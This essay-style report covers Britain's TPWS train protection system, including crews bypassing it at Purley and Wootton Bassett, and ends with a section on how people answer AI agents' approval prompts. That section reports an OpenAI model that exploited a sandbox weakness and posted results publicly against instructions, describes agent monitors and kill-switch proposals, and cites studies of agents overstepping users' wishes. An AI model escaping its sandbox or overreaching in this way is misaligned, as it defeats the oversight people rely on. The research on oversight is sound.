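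TPWS therefore mainly protects a train whose driver never notices the red signal, or notices it very late. A driver who misses the yellows at high speed but sees the red will usually brake at about the same point as TPWS would. This comparison assumes a typical sensor position and old trains. With 12% brakes, the Purley train could have stopped from 80 mph in about 540 metres, and might have stopped before the junction or reached it at walking pace.

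### Signals and faults outside its reach

The law required TPWS at signals that protect junctions, and about 13,000 signals have it, some 42% of the total. Most of the 17,000 to 18,000 signals on plain line, where the main danger is running into the back of the train ahead, do not. The Train Protection Strategy Group estimated the harm from SPADs at these plain-line signals at 0.29 deaths a year, counting injuries as fractions of a death. Fitting each signal would cost about £25,000. Even if TPWS prevented all of that harm, the benefit would justify fitting only about 630 signals.

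Even at a signal with TPWS, a driver can defeat it by crossing the overspeed sensor slowly and then accelerating. The train stop will apply the brakes at the red signal, but the train may by then be going too fast to stop within the overlap beyond it. Slippery rails also weaken any system that relies on the brakes. In 2021 a train approaching Salisbury slid past a red signal with its emergency brakes on and hit another train.

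Engineers also fitted overspeed sensors before buffer stops and about 1,150 of the sharper speed reductions. At these reductions the sensor triggers the brakes only at about 50% above the limit, which keeps trains from overturning but does not make drivers obey the limit. A train could take a 60 mph curve at 85 mph without setting it off. Overspeeding is still a problem, and RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists it as one of the five themes from the year's work.

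TPWS also fails in a more dangerous way than AWS. The train must detect a tone before it brakes, so a dead loop leaves it unprotected, whereas a dead AWS electromagnet only causes an unnecessary horn. To limit the danger, the designers added circuits that monitor the loops. On lines with colour-light signals, a detected fault at a red signal holds the previous signal at red as well. Rail Engineer reports that the move away from a fail-safe design raised concerns during safety approval. The project team argued that an equipment fault would do harm only if a driver missed the same signal, and that this was much less likely than a driver missing a signal with no protection.

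That argument has held up well. Between January 2002 and April 2013, TPWS should have braked trains after 1,770 SPADs, and it failed to do so properly five times. Two of the five trains had TPWS isolated because of a known fault. In another case a technician had wrongly removed a fuse, in another a power failure had put out the signal, and the cause of the fifth failure is unknown.

### TPWS was under way before Southall

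Work on TPWS began at least two and a half years before the Southall crash, though people sometimes describe it as the railway's response to the crash. In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that he accepted advice against network-wide fitting of ATP, which continuously supervises a train's speed. In the same answer (Hansard, 1995), he described a project to enhance AWS so that it would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast. Engineers were already drawing up a detailed specification for it.

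The decision against ATP, which was based on a 1994 British Rail report, had led directly to this project. Accidents that ATP could prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides.

British Rail and Railtrack still had to look for cheaper ways to reduce the risk. Much of the cost of ATP came from fitting it to trains, and every train already had AWS equipment connected to its brakes, so the engineers asked whether AWS could do more. They called the result Enhanced AWS until they noticed that the initials, EAWS, would be bad publicity.

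The development contract went to Redifon MEL, which had already built a system for London Underground that checked that trains opened their doors on the correct side. In trials on the Thameslink route, a train going slightly faster than 70 mph set off the overspeed sensor and stopped within a 183-metre overlap.

Ministers laid the Railway Safety Regulations before Parliament on 10 August 1999, according to Hansard (2000), and set a deadline of 1 January 2004 for fitting TPWS. The Ladbroke Grove collision happened eight weeks later. According to Rail Engineer, one of the first meetings to plan the installation took place near Paddington station that day.

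Southall may have made it easier to pass the regulations, and Ladbroke Grove certainly sped up the work, which finished in 2003. Railtrack first expected to fit about 20% of signals, but the final share was more than twice that. A 1997 study had found that fitting 15% to 18% of signals would remove 90% of the risk, so more than half of the signals fitted addressed roughly the last tenth of it.

### What the Joint Inquiry had to weigh

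After Ladbroke Grove, the government asked Sir David Davies, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, to review the options. It also set up a Joint Inquiry into train protection under Professor Uff and Lord Cullen, who were leading the inquiries into the two crashes. The Joint Inquiry sat from 18 September to 27 October 2000, according to The National Archives, and reported in March 2001.

Davies had estimated that basic TPWS would prevent about 70% of the accidents that a perfect ATP system would, TPWS+ about 75%, and a real ATP system 98%. The inquiry also had a forecast that, without better protection, Britain would have 25 train accidents and 88 deaths between 2000 and 2029. An ideal system would prevent 63 of those deaths.

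Putting these figures together gives a rough idea of the lives at stake, if each system avoided deaths in the same proportion as accidents.

| System | Share of preventable accidents avoided | Deaths avoided over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic TPWS | 70% | 44 |
| TPWS+ | 75% | 47 |
| ATP | 98% | 62 |

On this estimate, ATP would save about 18 more lives than basic TPWS over 30 years. The gap is probably somewhat wider, because TPWS is least effective with fast trains, whose collisions tend to be the worst. The inquiry thought TPWS might prevent up to two-thirds of the deaths that ATP could.

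In 1999 Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of SPAD accidents for about 20% of the cost of ATP, according to *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004). Estimates for a national ATP system in the mid-1990s ranged from about £600 million to £750 million, so 20% would have been £120 million to £150 million. TPWS cost about £560 million, with £500 million spent on the track and £60 million on the trains. The increase came partly from fitting more signals, and ATP might well have overrun its estimates too, but TPWS was much less clearly a bargain than it had seemed.

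At that price, saving 44 lives would cost nearly £13 million each. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had valued preventing a death at £2.65 million in its assessment of TPWS, according to Hansard (2002). Counting injuries and wrecked trains would lower the cost per life, though probably not to the HSE's figure.

Once the railway had committed to TPWS, the case for ATP could count only the lives that TPWS would not save. Dividing ATP's cost of £600 million to £750 million by those 18 lives gives £33 million to £42 million per life. In 1994, before there was a cheaper system to compare it with, the industry had put the cost of ATP at about £14 million per life.

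The Joint Inquiry recommended both TPWS and full automatic protection. It wanted TPWS finished on the accelerated timetable, with TPWS+ added on high-speed lines. It also wanted full automatic protection, using the new European Train Control System, by 2008 on all routes where trains exceeded 160 km/h (100 mph), as Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported. The inquiry saw TPWS as a quick and cheap stopgap, and worried that it was least effective where the risk was greatest. More than one expert also told the inquiry that refinements were making TPWS too complicated for the benefit.

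In 2002 an industry report rejected the inquiry's timetable for full protection. It put the cost at £75 million per life saved and argued that rushing the work would cause more deaths, because passengers would switch to the roads. According to Riddington and colleagues, the government accepted the case against following the inquiry's recommendations.

The same paper questions how officials had reached such conclusions since 1994. British Rail's analysis left out catastrophes because there was no agreed way to value them. Riddington and colleagues, whose paper grew out of work for the Joint Inquiry, simulated 25 years of accidents on the line between Paddington and Didcot 1,000 times. Each simulated year had a random number of accidents, usually none, and each accident had a random number of casualties, with a small chance of a disaster. If accidents average one every 20 years, for example,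 about 29% of 25-year periods will have none, and a few will have several. ATP was worth its cost in more than half of the simulations.

The disagreement was probably mostly about the inputs rather than the use of simulation. A few disasters raise the average benefit above the typical one, so if ATP was worthwhile in most runs, a conventional average using the same figures should have favoured it too. Riddington and colleagues included large disasters and argued for a value of about £3.2 million per life, while Railtrack had suggested £1.34 million. They also chose a line that had just had two fatal crashes, so their result is weak evidence about ATP on the rest of the network.

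TPWS has lasted much longer than planned. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, an account from the regulator, ORR, says it was meant to last no longer than ten years. In 2015 the Train Protection Strategy Group expected it to stay in use for another 25 to 35 years. ORR still counts all 28 of the inquiries' recommendations on train protection as closed or addressed, but this evidently does not mean that the railway carried out each one as written.

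### What happened to SPADs

The number of SPADs fell sharply in the decade after Ladbroke Grove, then began to rise. The counts below come from the Train Protection Strategy Group, which used RSSB's data.

| Twelve months to | SPADs |
|---|---|
| Shortly before October 1999 | 674 |
| June 2009 | 277 |
| September 2012 | 238 |
| December 2014 | 291 |

TPWS can account for only part of the fall, since it usually stops a train after it has passed the red signal. Drivers may have approached red signals more slowly to avoid setting off the sensor. But in the same years companies were teaching drivers to respond promptly to the first warning and approach red signals slowly, which the industry calls defensive or professional driving.

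TPWS should reduce the danger of each SPAD more than the number of SPADs. RSSB estimates that danger from how far the train ran past the signal and how bad a collision would have been. By June 2009, the total risk had fallen to 11.8% of its March 2001 level. Britain had more than 500 SPADs a year around the time of the Joint Inquiry, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. If the figure was 500, the number of SPADs fell by a little under half and the average risk per SPAD by almost four-fifths.

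This is slightly more than the 70% that Davies had expected of TPWS, but the industry also credits the fall to the scrapping of its old Mark 1 carriages and its general drive against SPADs. Nobody has separated the three effects.

Between 1992 and 1999, about one SPAD accident a year killed somebody. According to Rail Engineer, no SPAD accident since 1999 in which a driver's mistake was the fundamental cause has led to a death or significant injury. At the earlier rate, Britain would have had about 20 fatal SPAD accidents in the two decades after the railway finished installing TPWS.

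If TPWS had prevented 70% of them and nothing else had changed, the expected number would be about six, and the chance of having none would be about one in 400. If the number of SPADs had also halved, the expected number would be about three, and the chance of having none would be about one in 20. So the railway has probably benefited from several improvements and some luck.

By the end of 2014, the system had intervened after 929 SPADs to stop trains whose drivers had not acted. From 2005 to 2014 it did this about once every five days nationwide, rarely enough that most drivers would go for years without experiencing it.

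Unnecessary braking was more common, especially at speed limits. TPWS stopped drivers of newer trains with better brakes when they were confident of slowing in time, sometimes because they were 1 or 2 mph over the set speed. At permanent speed restrictions there were 59 of these interventions a month in 2004 and 2005, and 36 a month in the two years to October 2014. The industry attributes the fall to drivers learning where the sensors were and adjusting their driving. A driver can silence a needless horn in under a second, but a needless TPWS stop takes at least a minute and the driver must report it to the signaller.

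SPADs have recently increased again. ORR reported a further rise in the year to March 2025, while the number of high-risk events stayed relatively stable. This fits a system that shortens overruns without preventing them, although high-risk events are so few that a small increase would be hard to detect.

### Why the horn stayed

AWS still sounds on trains that have TPWS, mainly because the two systems protect trains at different stages. At 125 mph, a train can stop before a red signal only if its driver responds to a yellow, and the AWS horn draws attention to the yellow. Most signals also have no TPWS, so the horn is the only automatic warning there. If a TPWS loop fails, the AWS magnets still work because the two systems share no track equipment.

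Keeping AWS was also cheap. The railway already had the magnets, and the TPWS unit was designed to replace the AWS box in the cab, using the same space and fixings. The new unit did both jobs, and a crew could install it in one night without taking the train out of service.

A railway can do without the AWS horn if trains have enough room to stop after passing a red signal. The Australian state of Victoria uses TPWS without AWS magnets, and its overlaps are long enough for this. Many British overlaps are about 183 metres, and lengthening them would mean moving signals or keeping trains further apart on lines that are already full.

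Drivers therefore still hear a horn at every yellow signal and can still cancel it by habit. TPWS has made the consequences less severe, most of all below about 75 mph. Combining the two systems in one box also had a drawback, because the original cab panel flashes the same light whether the brakes came on after a slow response to a horn or after the train passed a red signal, and the driver presses the same button to acknowledge either.

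## Resetting and isolating trains fitted with TPWS

A driver cannot cancel a TPWS stop, but every cab has a way to release the brakes afterwards so the train can move again, and a switch or valve to isolate the equipment. Crews have misused both. Some drivers have released the brakes after a TPWS stop and driven on without finding out why the train stopped, which the industry calls reset and continue. Others have isolated the equipment so that it could not apply the brakes.

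### Driving on after a stop

McLeod and colleagues described reset and continue in the sixteenth of their twenty situations. A driver passes a red signal and TPWS applies the brakes, but the driver does not notice the TPWS light. The driver thinks AWS has braked the train for no reason, resets the equipment and departs. The mistake is understandable because a driver who believes the signal was green has no reason to expect a TPWS stop, and AWS faults do sometimes stop trains.

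Something very like this happened at Newport in May 2006. According to RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), a freight driver misread a signal and passed it at red. TPWS stopped the train, but the panel was outside the driver's main field of view and he did not see its light flash. He reset the equipment and carried on, not knowing he had passed a red signal.

The same operator, English Welsh and Scottish Railway, had two more cases that summer. At Reading in July, the driver realised that he had passed a red signal, but reset TPWS and drove on because he thought he should move the train somewhere safer.

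The third case was at Purley on 18 August 2006, where a driver with 36 years' experience had just reversed a train of empty wagons into a platform. He stopped 12.9 metres from the signal, which was on a gantry five metres above the rails, and he could not see it from his seat. He could see the signal for the next platform, which turned green for a passenger train. He mistook it for his own and set off, and TPWS stopped him 35 metres past his own signal, which was red.

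Unlike the Newport driver, he knew that TPWS had stopped him but thought it had done so by mistake. He had had two false stops at Purley before. A few minutes earlier he had also pressed the override button, which briefly disables the TPWS sensor at a signal, and RAIB thought this had probably confused him. He could see green signals further along the line he expected to take, so he reset the equipment and continued.

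His train ran through a set of points that the signaller had set for the passenger train. The passenger driver had seen the danger and stopped from about 12 mph while still in the platform. The signaller saw from the control panel that the freight train was moving, but had no direct radio link to its cab, so he put the next signal to red. The freight train stopped there, about 1.5 km beyond the signal it had passed.

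RAIB counted 22 cases of reset and continue across Britain between July 2001 and the summer of 2007, or three to four a year. Passenger operators had 18 of them. In four of the last 50 TPWS stops at signals (8%), the driver drove on without permission. With so few cases, the underlying share could have been anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

Even the low end of that range matters to estimates of how well TPWS works. When the Train Protection Strategy Group estimated the remaining risk in 2015, it allowed a 2% chance that TPWS would fail when needed. This covered equipment faults, wrongful isolation and a nominal amount of reset and continue, and the group assumed that the industry had already solved the reset problem. The 8% and the 2% are not directly comparable, because a train that has stopped and restarted is usually moving slowly and may not hit anything. But if drivers were still resetting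 at close to the earlier rate, the group's estimate of 0.66 deaths a year, counting injuries as fractions of a death, was too low.

### Telling the driver why the train stopped

The original panel has a single light, so the driver has to work out why the brakes came on and, according to Rail Engineer, may conclude that the equipment is faulty. RAIB said drivers could also confuse these stops with braking by the vigilance device, which checks that the driver is awake.

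RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, completed in 2007, tested a prototype unit in a simulator. With the existing equipment, drivers correctly identified the cause of the braking 65% of the time on average, compared with 92% with the prototype. A second RSSB project, *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, developed further panel options between 2007 and 2009.

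By 2015 the Train Protection Strategy Group had decided that all new trains running on lines with TPWS would have three indicator lights. The lights show whether a train was stopped because it passed a red signal, because it approached too fast, or because the driver responded late to the AWS horn. For existing trains, the group promised only that RSSB and the operators would assess whether to change the panel. Trains often stay in service for thirty years or more, so a driver may have to use both panels.

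The new lights would probably have made less difference in the three 2006 cases than the simulator results suggest. The Newport driver did not look at the panel, and he might also have missed three lights in the same place. The Reading driver already knew what he had done. The Purley driver might have benefited, because a light meaning "you have passed a red signal" is harder to dismiss than one meaning only that the brakes are on. But he already distrusted TPWS at that station and might have decided that the new light was wrong.

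### Speaking to the signaller

After an automatic stop, the Rule Book (the industry's operating rules) requires the driver to contact the signaller immediately and not to move without permission. The driver then speaks to someone who does not share his mistake. At Purley, the signaller could have told the driver that his signal was red and that the points ahead were set for another train.

The equipment cannot check whether the driver has made the call, and the brakes release after about a minute either way. Instead of waiting, the Purley driver took out the key that selects forward or reverse and put it back, which shut down the cab controls and restarted them. This took about 30 seconds, and RAIB found that other freight drivers did the same. It recommended that the industry's standards prevent the key from resetting TPWS.

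Poor training also weakened the rule. The operator's 1999 training video on TPWS did not mention calling the signaller, and the manager who assessed the Purley driver had never been trained in TPWS.

### Wootton Bassett, 7 March 2015

The most serious known case of a crew disabling TPWS involved Tangmere, a steam locomotive built in 1947. Its restorers had fitted it with AWS and TPWS. It was hauling 13 coaches from Bristol to Southend for West Coast Railways, a charter operator.

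RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) explains how the crew could stop AWS and TPWS from applying the brakes without disabling the warnings. Both systems apply the brakes through a single valve, which opens when it loses electrical power. Opening a small tap near the cab floor, called the isolating cock, let air pressure hold that valve shut. The horn still sounded and the panel still lit up, but neither system could apply the brakes.

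As the train approached the junction, steam and smoke obscured the windscreen, so the driver had his head out of the side window. The fireman was feeding the boiler. The train was travelling at 59 mph when it passed a portable magnet that warned of a temporary 85 mph limit. The magnet set off another horn that called for no action, because the train's top speed was 75 mph.

The driver took 4.1 seconds to cancel the horn, but the equipment allowed only 2.7 seconds, so the brakes came on. The rules required him to let the train stop and then call the signaller. Instead he signalled to the fireman, who crossed the cab and opened the isolating cock. The brakes released about 12 seconds after coming on, by which time the train had slowed by 8 mph.

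During those 12 seconds the train passed a second magnet, for a signal showing a single yellow. The horn sounded again and the driver cancelled it within half a second. He believed there had been only one warning, for the speed limit, and he never saw the yellow signal. His attention was on releasing the brakes, which came off about a second and a half before the train passed the signal.

The speed limit sign may have added to the confusion. Engineers had put it between the yellow signal and its magnet, which the standards forbid, so the driver probably saw it just as the second horn sounded. They had followed a drawing based on the magnet being about 200 metres from the signal, but it was almost 280 metres away.

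The next signal, two kilometres on, was red, with two TPWS overspeed sensors on its approach. The train passed the first at 52 mph, below its set speed of 65 mph, and the second at 53 mph, above its set speed of 45 mph. This triggered a brake demand, but the cock was still open, so the brakes did not apply. The driver saw the red signal from no more than about 230 metres away and braked fully. The train stopped across the junction, about 550 metres past the signal according to RAIB, and almost 700 metres past it according to the summary of the later prosecution in ORR (2016).

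A high-speed train from Swansea to Paddington had cleared the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the red signal. The steam train was braking gently, at about 3.6% of gravity. At that rate it would have taken roughly another half-minute to reach the line the Swansea train had used, so the gap between the two trains was a little over a minute.

RAIB calculated that with TPWS working, the train would still have run about 420 metres past the red signal, because its brakes were so weak, but would have stopped clear of the Swansea train's line. AWS had applied the brakes earlier, about 340 metres before the yellow signal. At the same braking rate, the train needed just under a kilometre to stop from 59 mph, so if the crew had not intervened, it would have stopped more than a kilometre short of the red signal.

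### Why the crew opened the cock

The driver told investigators that a steam train takes a long time to get going again and that stopping would probably have delayed other trains. Neither he nor the fireman fully understood that opening the cock also disabled TPWS. They probably thought they were getting rid of one unnecessary brake application.

They were also following a habit. The crew on the outward journey had opened the cock twice that day in the depot at Bristol, after missing warnings at walking pace or slightly faster. RAIB obtained recorder data for three earlier days on the main line, and crews had used the cock to get round an AWS stop on two. Nobody knows why the company had kept the data for those particular days, so they may not be typical. Witnesses' estimates of how often crews did this ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years.

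The habit began with a horn that drivers could not always hear. The horn produced 90 to 95 decibels, while the noise in a steam locomotive's cab reached about 91. RSSB's guidance is that an alarm should be at least 15 decibels louder than its surroundings, or about 106 in that cab. The AWS standard capped the horn at 95, so no horn could have met both. The engineer who checked the design wrote that the horn was not loud enough in some conditions, but certified it with a flashing orange light as a supplement.

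The light was above the driver's head and could blend with the glow from the fire. The sunflower display also did not help a driver who had missed the horn, because the disc shows all black both for a green signal and for a warning that the driver has not yet cancelled (RSSB, *AWS & TPWS Handbook*, 2015).

Several safeguards against misuse had also lapsed. The cock was supposed to carry a plastic seal, but most crew members who spoke to RAIB had never seen one on it. The recorder channel that logged use of the cock had been broken for more than ten months. The standard required the isolating device to be out of the driver's reach from the driving position. On Tangmere it was, but the fireman could reach it. West Coast Railways no longer sent a traction inspector, a supervisor who rides in the cab, on every steam train.

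### Consequences for the operator

When the driver reported the incident by radio, he said that the signal before the red one had been green. The signaller's panel had no SPAD alarm, so he treated the report as a signalling fault and let the same driver take the train on to Swindon. While they were talking, the fireman closed the cock. Tests later found nothing wrong with the signal.

Network Rail, which runs the track, suspended the company from the whole network on 1 April 2015 and let it back on 7 May, after it had made changes, including routine checks of recorder data. ORR considered revoking the company's safety certificate but instead ordered it to review how it managed safety.

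On 2 October another of the company's steam locomotives was pushing a coach slowly near Doncaster when TPWS stopped it. The driver applied the brakes and called the signaller, as the rules require. While he had his back to the controls to use the radio, the fireman switched the equipment off and on again. This cleared the brake command, and the fireman released the brakes and set the locomotive moving. The driver noticed and stopped it. The fireman said he had known he should not do this but had wanted to save time.

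On 24 November ORR banned the company's steam trains until their locomotives had an effective way to prevent such interference. In February 2016 it banned all of the company's trains, saying that board members had interfered with staff making safety decisions. It lifted the ban on 28 March, after the company promised a safety committee with an independent chairman, traction inspectors on most steam trains and a trial of cameras in the cabs.

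The company and the Wootton Bassett driver pleaded guilty to health and safety offences in 2016. The court fined the company £200,000 and gave the driver a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months. ORR said the company had lacked the procedures, training and monitoring to stop deliberate misuse of TPWS. By July 2017, ORR considered all three of RAIB's recommendations to the company implemented, according to a letter from one of its officials (Stewart, 2017).

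### Defeating a warning, a stop or a procedure

The cases in this section differ from the thoughtless cancelling of a horn, and they also differ from one another.

| What people defeat | Example | What still protects the train |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | A driver cancels the horn without checking the signal, as probably happened at Didcot in 2007 | The signal, and TPWS if the red signal has it |
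| The stop | The fireman opens the isolating cock at Wootton Bassett | The horn, and the driver's own braking |
| The procedure after the stop | The driver resets TPWS at Purley in 2006 and drives on | The signaller, other drivers and the next signal |

Disabling the brakes is deliberate, unlike cancelling a horn by habit. At Wootton Bassett, it took two people. Drivers who reset TPWS and continue also release the brakes deliberately, but often do not know that they have passed a red signal, as at Newport and Purley.

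A clearer panel may help a driver who has misunderstood why the train stopped. It would not have helped at Wootton Bassett, where the driver knew that AWS had applied the brakes and knew the rule. The remedies there were to make the horn audible to the driver and to put the cock out of the fireman's reach.

Bypassing one safeguard can also lead a driver to miss others. Opening the cock at Wootton Bassett meant the train never stopped, so the driver did not make the call to the signaller. Because he was busy with the brakes, he cancelled the next horn without realising it was a new one.

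### The rules on isolation

Under the Rule Book, as RAIB described it in 2016, a driver must not take a train into passenger service with AWS isolated or with the seal on its isolating device broken. Once the train is in service, the driver may isolate AWS only if it is defective or if the track layout prevents it from working. The driver must first stop and call the signaller, and may continue only under certain conditions.

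A separate switch isolates TPWS and leaves AWS working. Drivers use it when they have to pass several red signals with permission, for instance in a section closed for engineering work, or when pushing a train from behind.

These rules are stricter than the 1997 wording, under which staff had to withdraw a train "without causing delay or cancellation". If setting off on a return journey counts as entering service, these rules would have required the Southall train to stay at Swansea until somebody turned it round.

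But they depend on somebody checking the equipment. Tangmere should not have left Bristol with an unsealed cock, but the driver who took over there had never known it to have a seal, so he did not find this odd. After the incident, West Coast Railways began recording the number on each seal and comparing it at successive examinations, so that staff could no longer remove a seal unnoticed.

The company also began analysing recorder data from each driver at least once a year. If, hypothetically, crews were bypassing the brakes on one day in ten, one day's data from a single driver would have a 10% chance of showing it. One day's data from each of the 29 drivers in the company's steam pool would have about a 95% chance of showing at least one case. By October 2015 the checks had found drivers who cancelled the AWS horn too late. Managers compared those times with the control room's log and confirmed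 that the drivers had reported the resulting stops.

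## How people answer approval prompts from AI systems

AI companies can log every answer users give to approval prompts, but a logged click, like a logged press of the AWS button, does not show whether the person was paying attention. Most published figures are about coding agents, programs that use a language model to write code and run commands on a person's computer, and stop along the way to ask permission.

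### Notices that stop an AI system

A halt warning can concern one command or a whole service.

The most common kind is the permission prompt. When a coding agent's settings do not let it take an action alone, such as running a command or contacting a website, it waits for the user to allow or refuse the action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to *Running Codex safely*.

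OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent's work as it develops. If something looks wrong, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can look into it and let the agent continue. OpenAI built it after a model designed for long tasks spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The model then posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the monitor pauses a session or how often users let the agent continue.

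Many monitoring alerts do not stop an agent from acting. Another OpenAI monitor, for example, reviews agents' work after they have acted. AiNews reported in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* that the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 conversations to human reviewers.

An alert could also suspend a training run or a deployed service until somebody restarts it. There seems to be no published record of how staff answer such alerts. In the nearest example, people at OpenAI, rather than an alert, paused internal access to the long-task model after seeing incidents like the one above. OpenAI restored limited access once it had tested new safeguards.

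Orders to shut a system down come from outside the company. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) describes emergency shutdown systems as standard in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when conditions become hazardous. For AI they are still mostly a proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). By late November, California and Congress had three proposals for emergency powers between them and had enacted none (Bureau of AI, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026)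 argues that it remains unclear who would give such an order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

| Notice | What stops the work | What the person decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The agent waits before one action | Whether to allow that action | Routine in coding agents |
| Monitor pause | Software pauses a running session | Whether the agent continues | In use, with no published data on the answers |
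| Suspension of a training run or service | Staff, in the known case | When to restart | Staff have done it, but automatic versions are undocumented |
| Shutdown order | A government | How to comply | Proposed in the United States |

Nearly all the measurements concern permission prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

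The approval rate alone cannot show whether users read the prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands and 25 others that the user does not want for ordinary reasons. A user who reads everything and refuses those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but only about a 14% chance of stopping at least one of the five dangerous commands.

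Careful reviewers may well approve more than 97% of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that OpenAI uses to judge Codex's requests. In tests it refused about 90% of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's wishes. In OpenAI's everyday work it approved about 99% of requests. The comparison is rough because the two companies' agents request different things, but a reviewer will approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them are fine.

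Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently do not approve everything, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. This difference must explain some of the gap between the two rates, though the figures do not show how much.

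### A planted dangerous command

Testing whether people read prompts requires a prompt whose right answer is known in advance. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

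The approvals here can't be explained by the action being fine. Some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway, because they had nothing of their own on the machine and could have assumed that a test was safe. The 13.6% is therefore better treated as a minimum for the share who read the prompt than as an estimate of that share, and developers protecting their own files would probably do better.

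Testers also refused less often as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation or tiredness could explain this decline. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who worked fastest and read least, unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

Even if habituation during the session caused the whole decline, it would explain only about 12 percentage points. Some 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on, before the session's prompts had much chance to habituate them. They may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to see the danger, or not cared.

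### Fewer prompts, with more problems among them

If people stop reading prompts because most are harmless, showing them only the doubtful ones should help. The closest available test is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), although the experiment had a broader purpose. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

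One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged beforehand, which included all seven that went too far. A third group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could always do it, had to ask, or could never do it.

| Group | Prompts per person | Share of prompts about overreach | Overreach prompts approved |
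|---|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| Saw flagged actions only | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

The second group saw fewer prompts and had far more reason to be suspicious of each. Its members spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group. They still approved slightly more of the overreach, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The students in the chemical-plant experiments did respond to the share of true alarms, but they could learn the odds over many trials. Yan's participants made only a handful of decisions, and the study took about 11 minutes.

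The third group did worst, mainly because people put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases when the AI was about to act, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. But the cause is uncertain, because the prompts each person saw depended on the rules they had chosen, and Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomising.

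Participants in this experiment probably read the prompts they approved. In the group that decided everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People who clicked without reading would have approved both at about the same rate. Many participants seem to have approved an action nobody had asked for because they liked the idea.

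Yan's groups differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts or of the share of prompts that mattered. An experiment that varied only one of these, over sessions long enough for a habit to form, would be more useful than another study reporting an approval rate.

More information does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a detailed display of the steps an agent had taken on a computer, and found that they missed small errors with large effects. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often agents should ask for confirmation, seven of eight participants disliked confirming only at the end of a task. This is good evidence that people want to catch mistakes midway, but not that they would catch them.

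### What developers say they do

Researchers can use surveys to study how people read approval prompts, which logs don't record. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used coding agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some presumably read some requests carefully and skimmed others.

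One-third also said they had become less careful over time. As with the drivers' reports of automatic cancelling, the true share is probably higher. One interviewee described the pressure: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

But more than three-quarters of the same respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these reports are accurate, a high overall approval rate could reflect people sensibly saving their attention for the prompts that need it. The planted command counts against this reading, because most testers approved it even though it was clearly dangerous.

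In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About 64% said they did so often for at least one type. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet and connected services (36%). Approval without close review can include a quick look that was sufficient, so the 64% does not measure how many developers approved actions blindly.

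In a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some of its actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the survey does not show a large one. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, perhaps because the changes give them something concrete to check.

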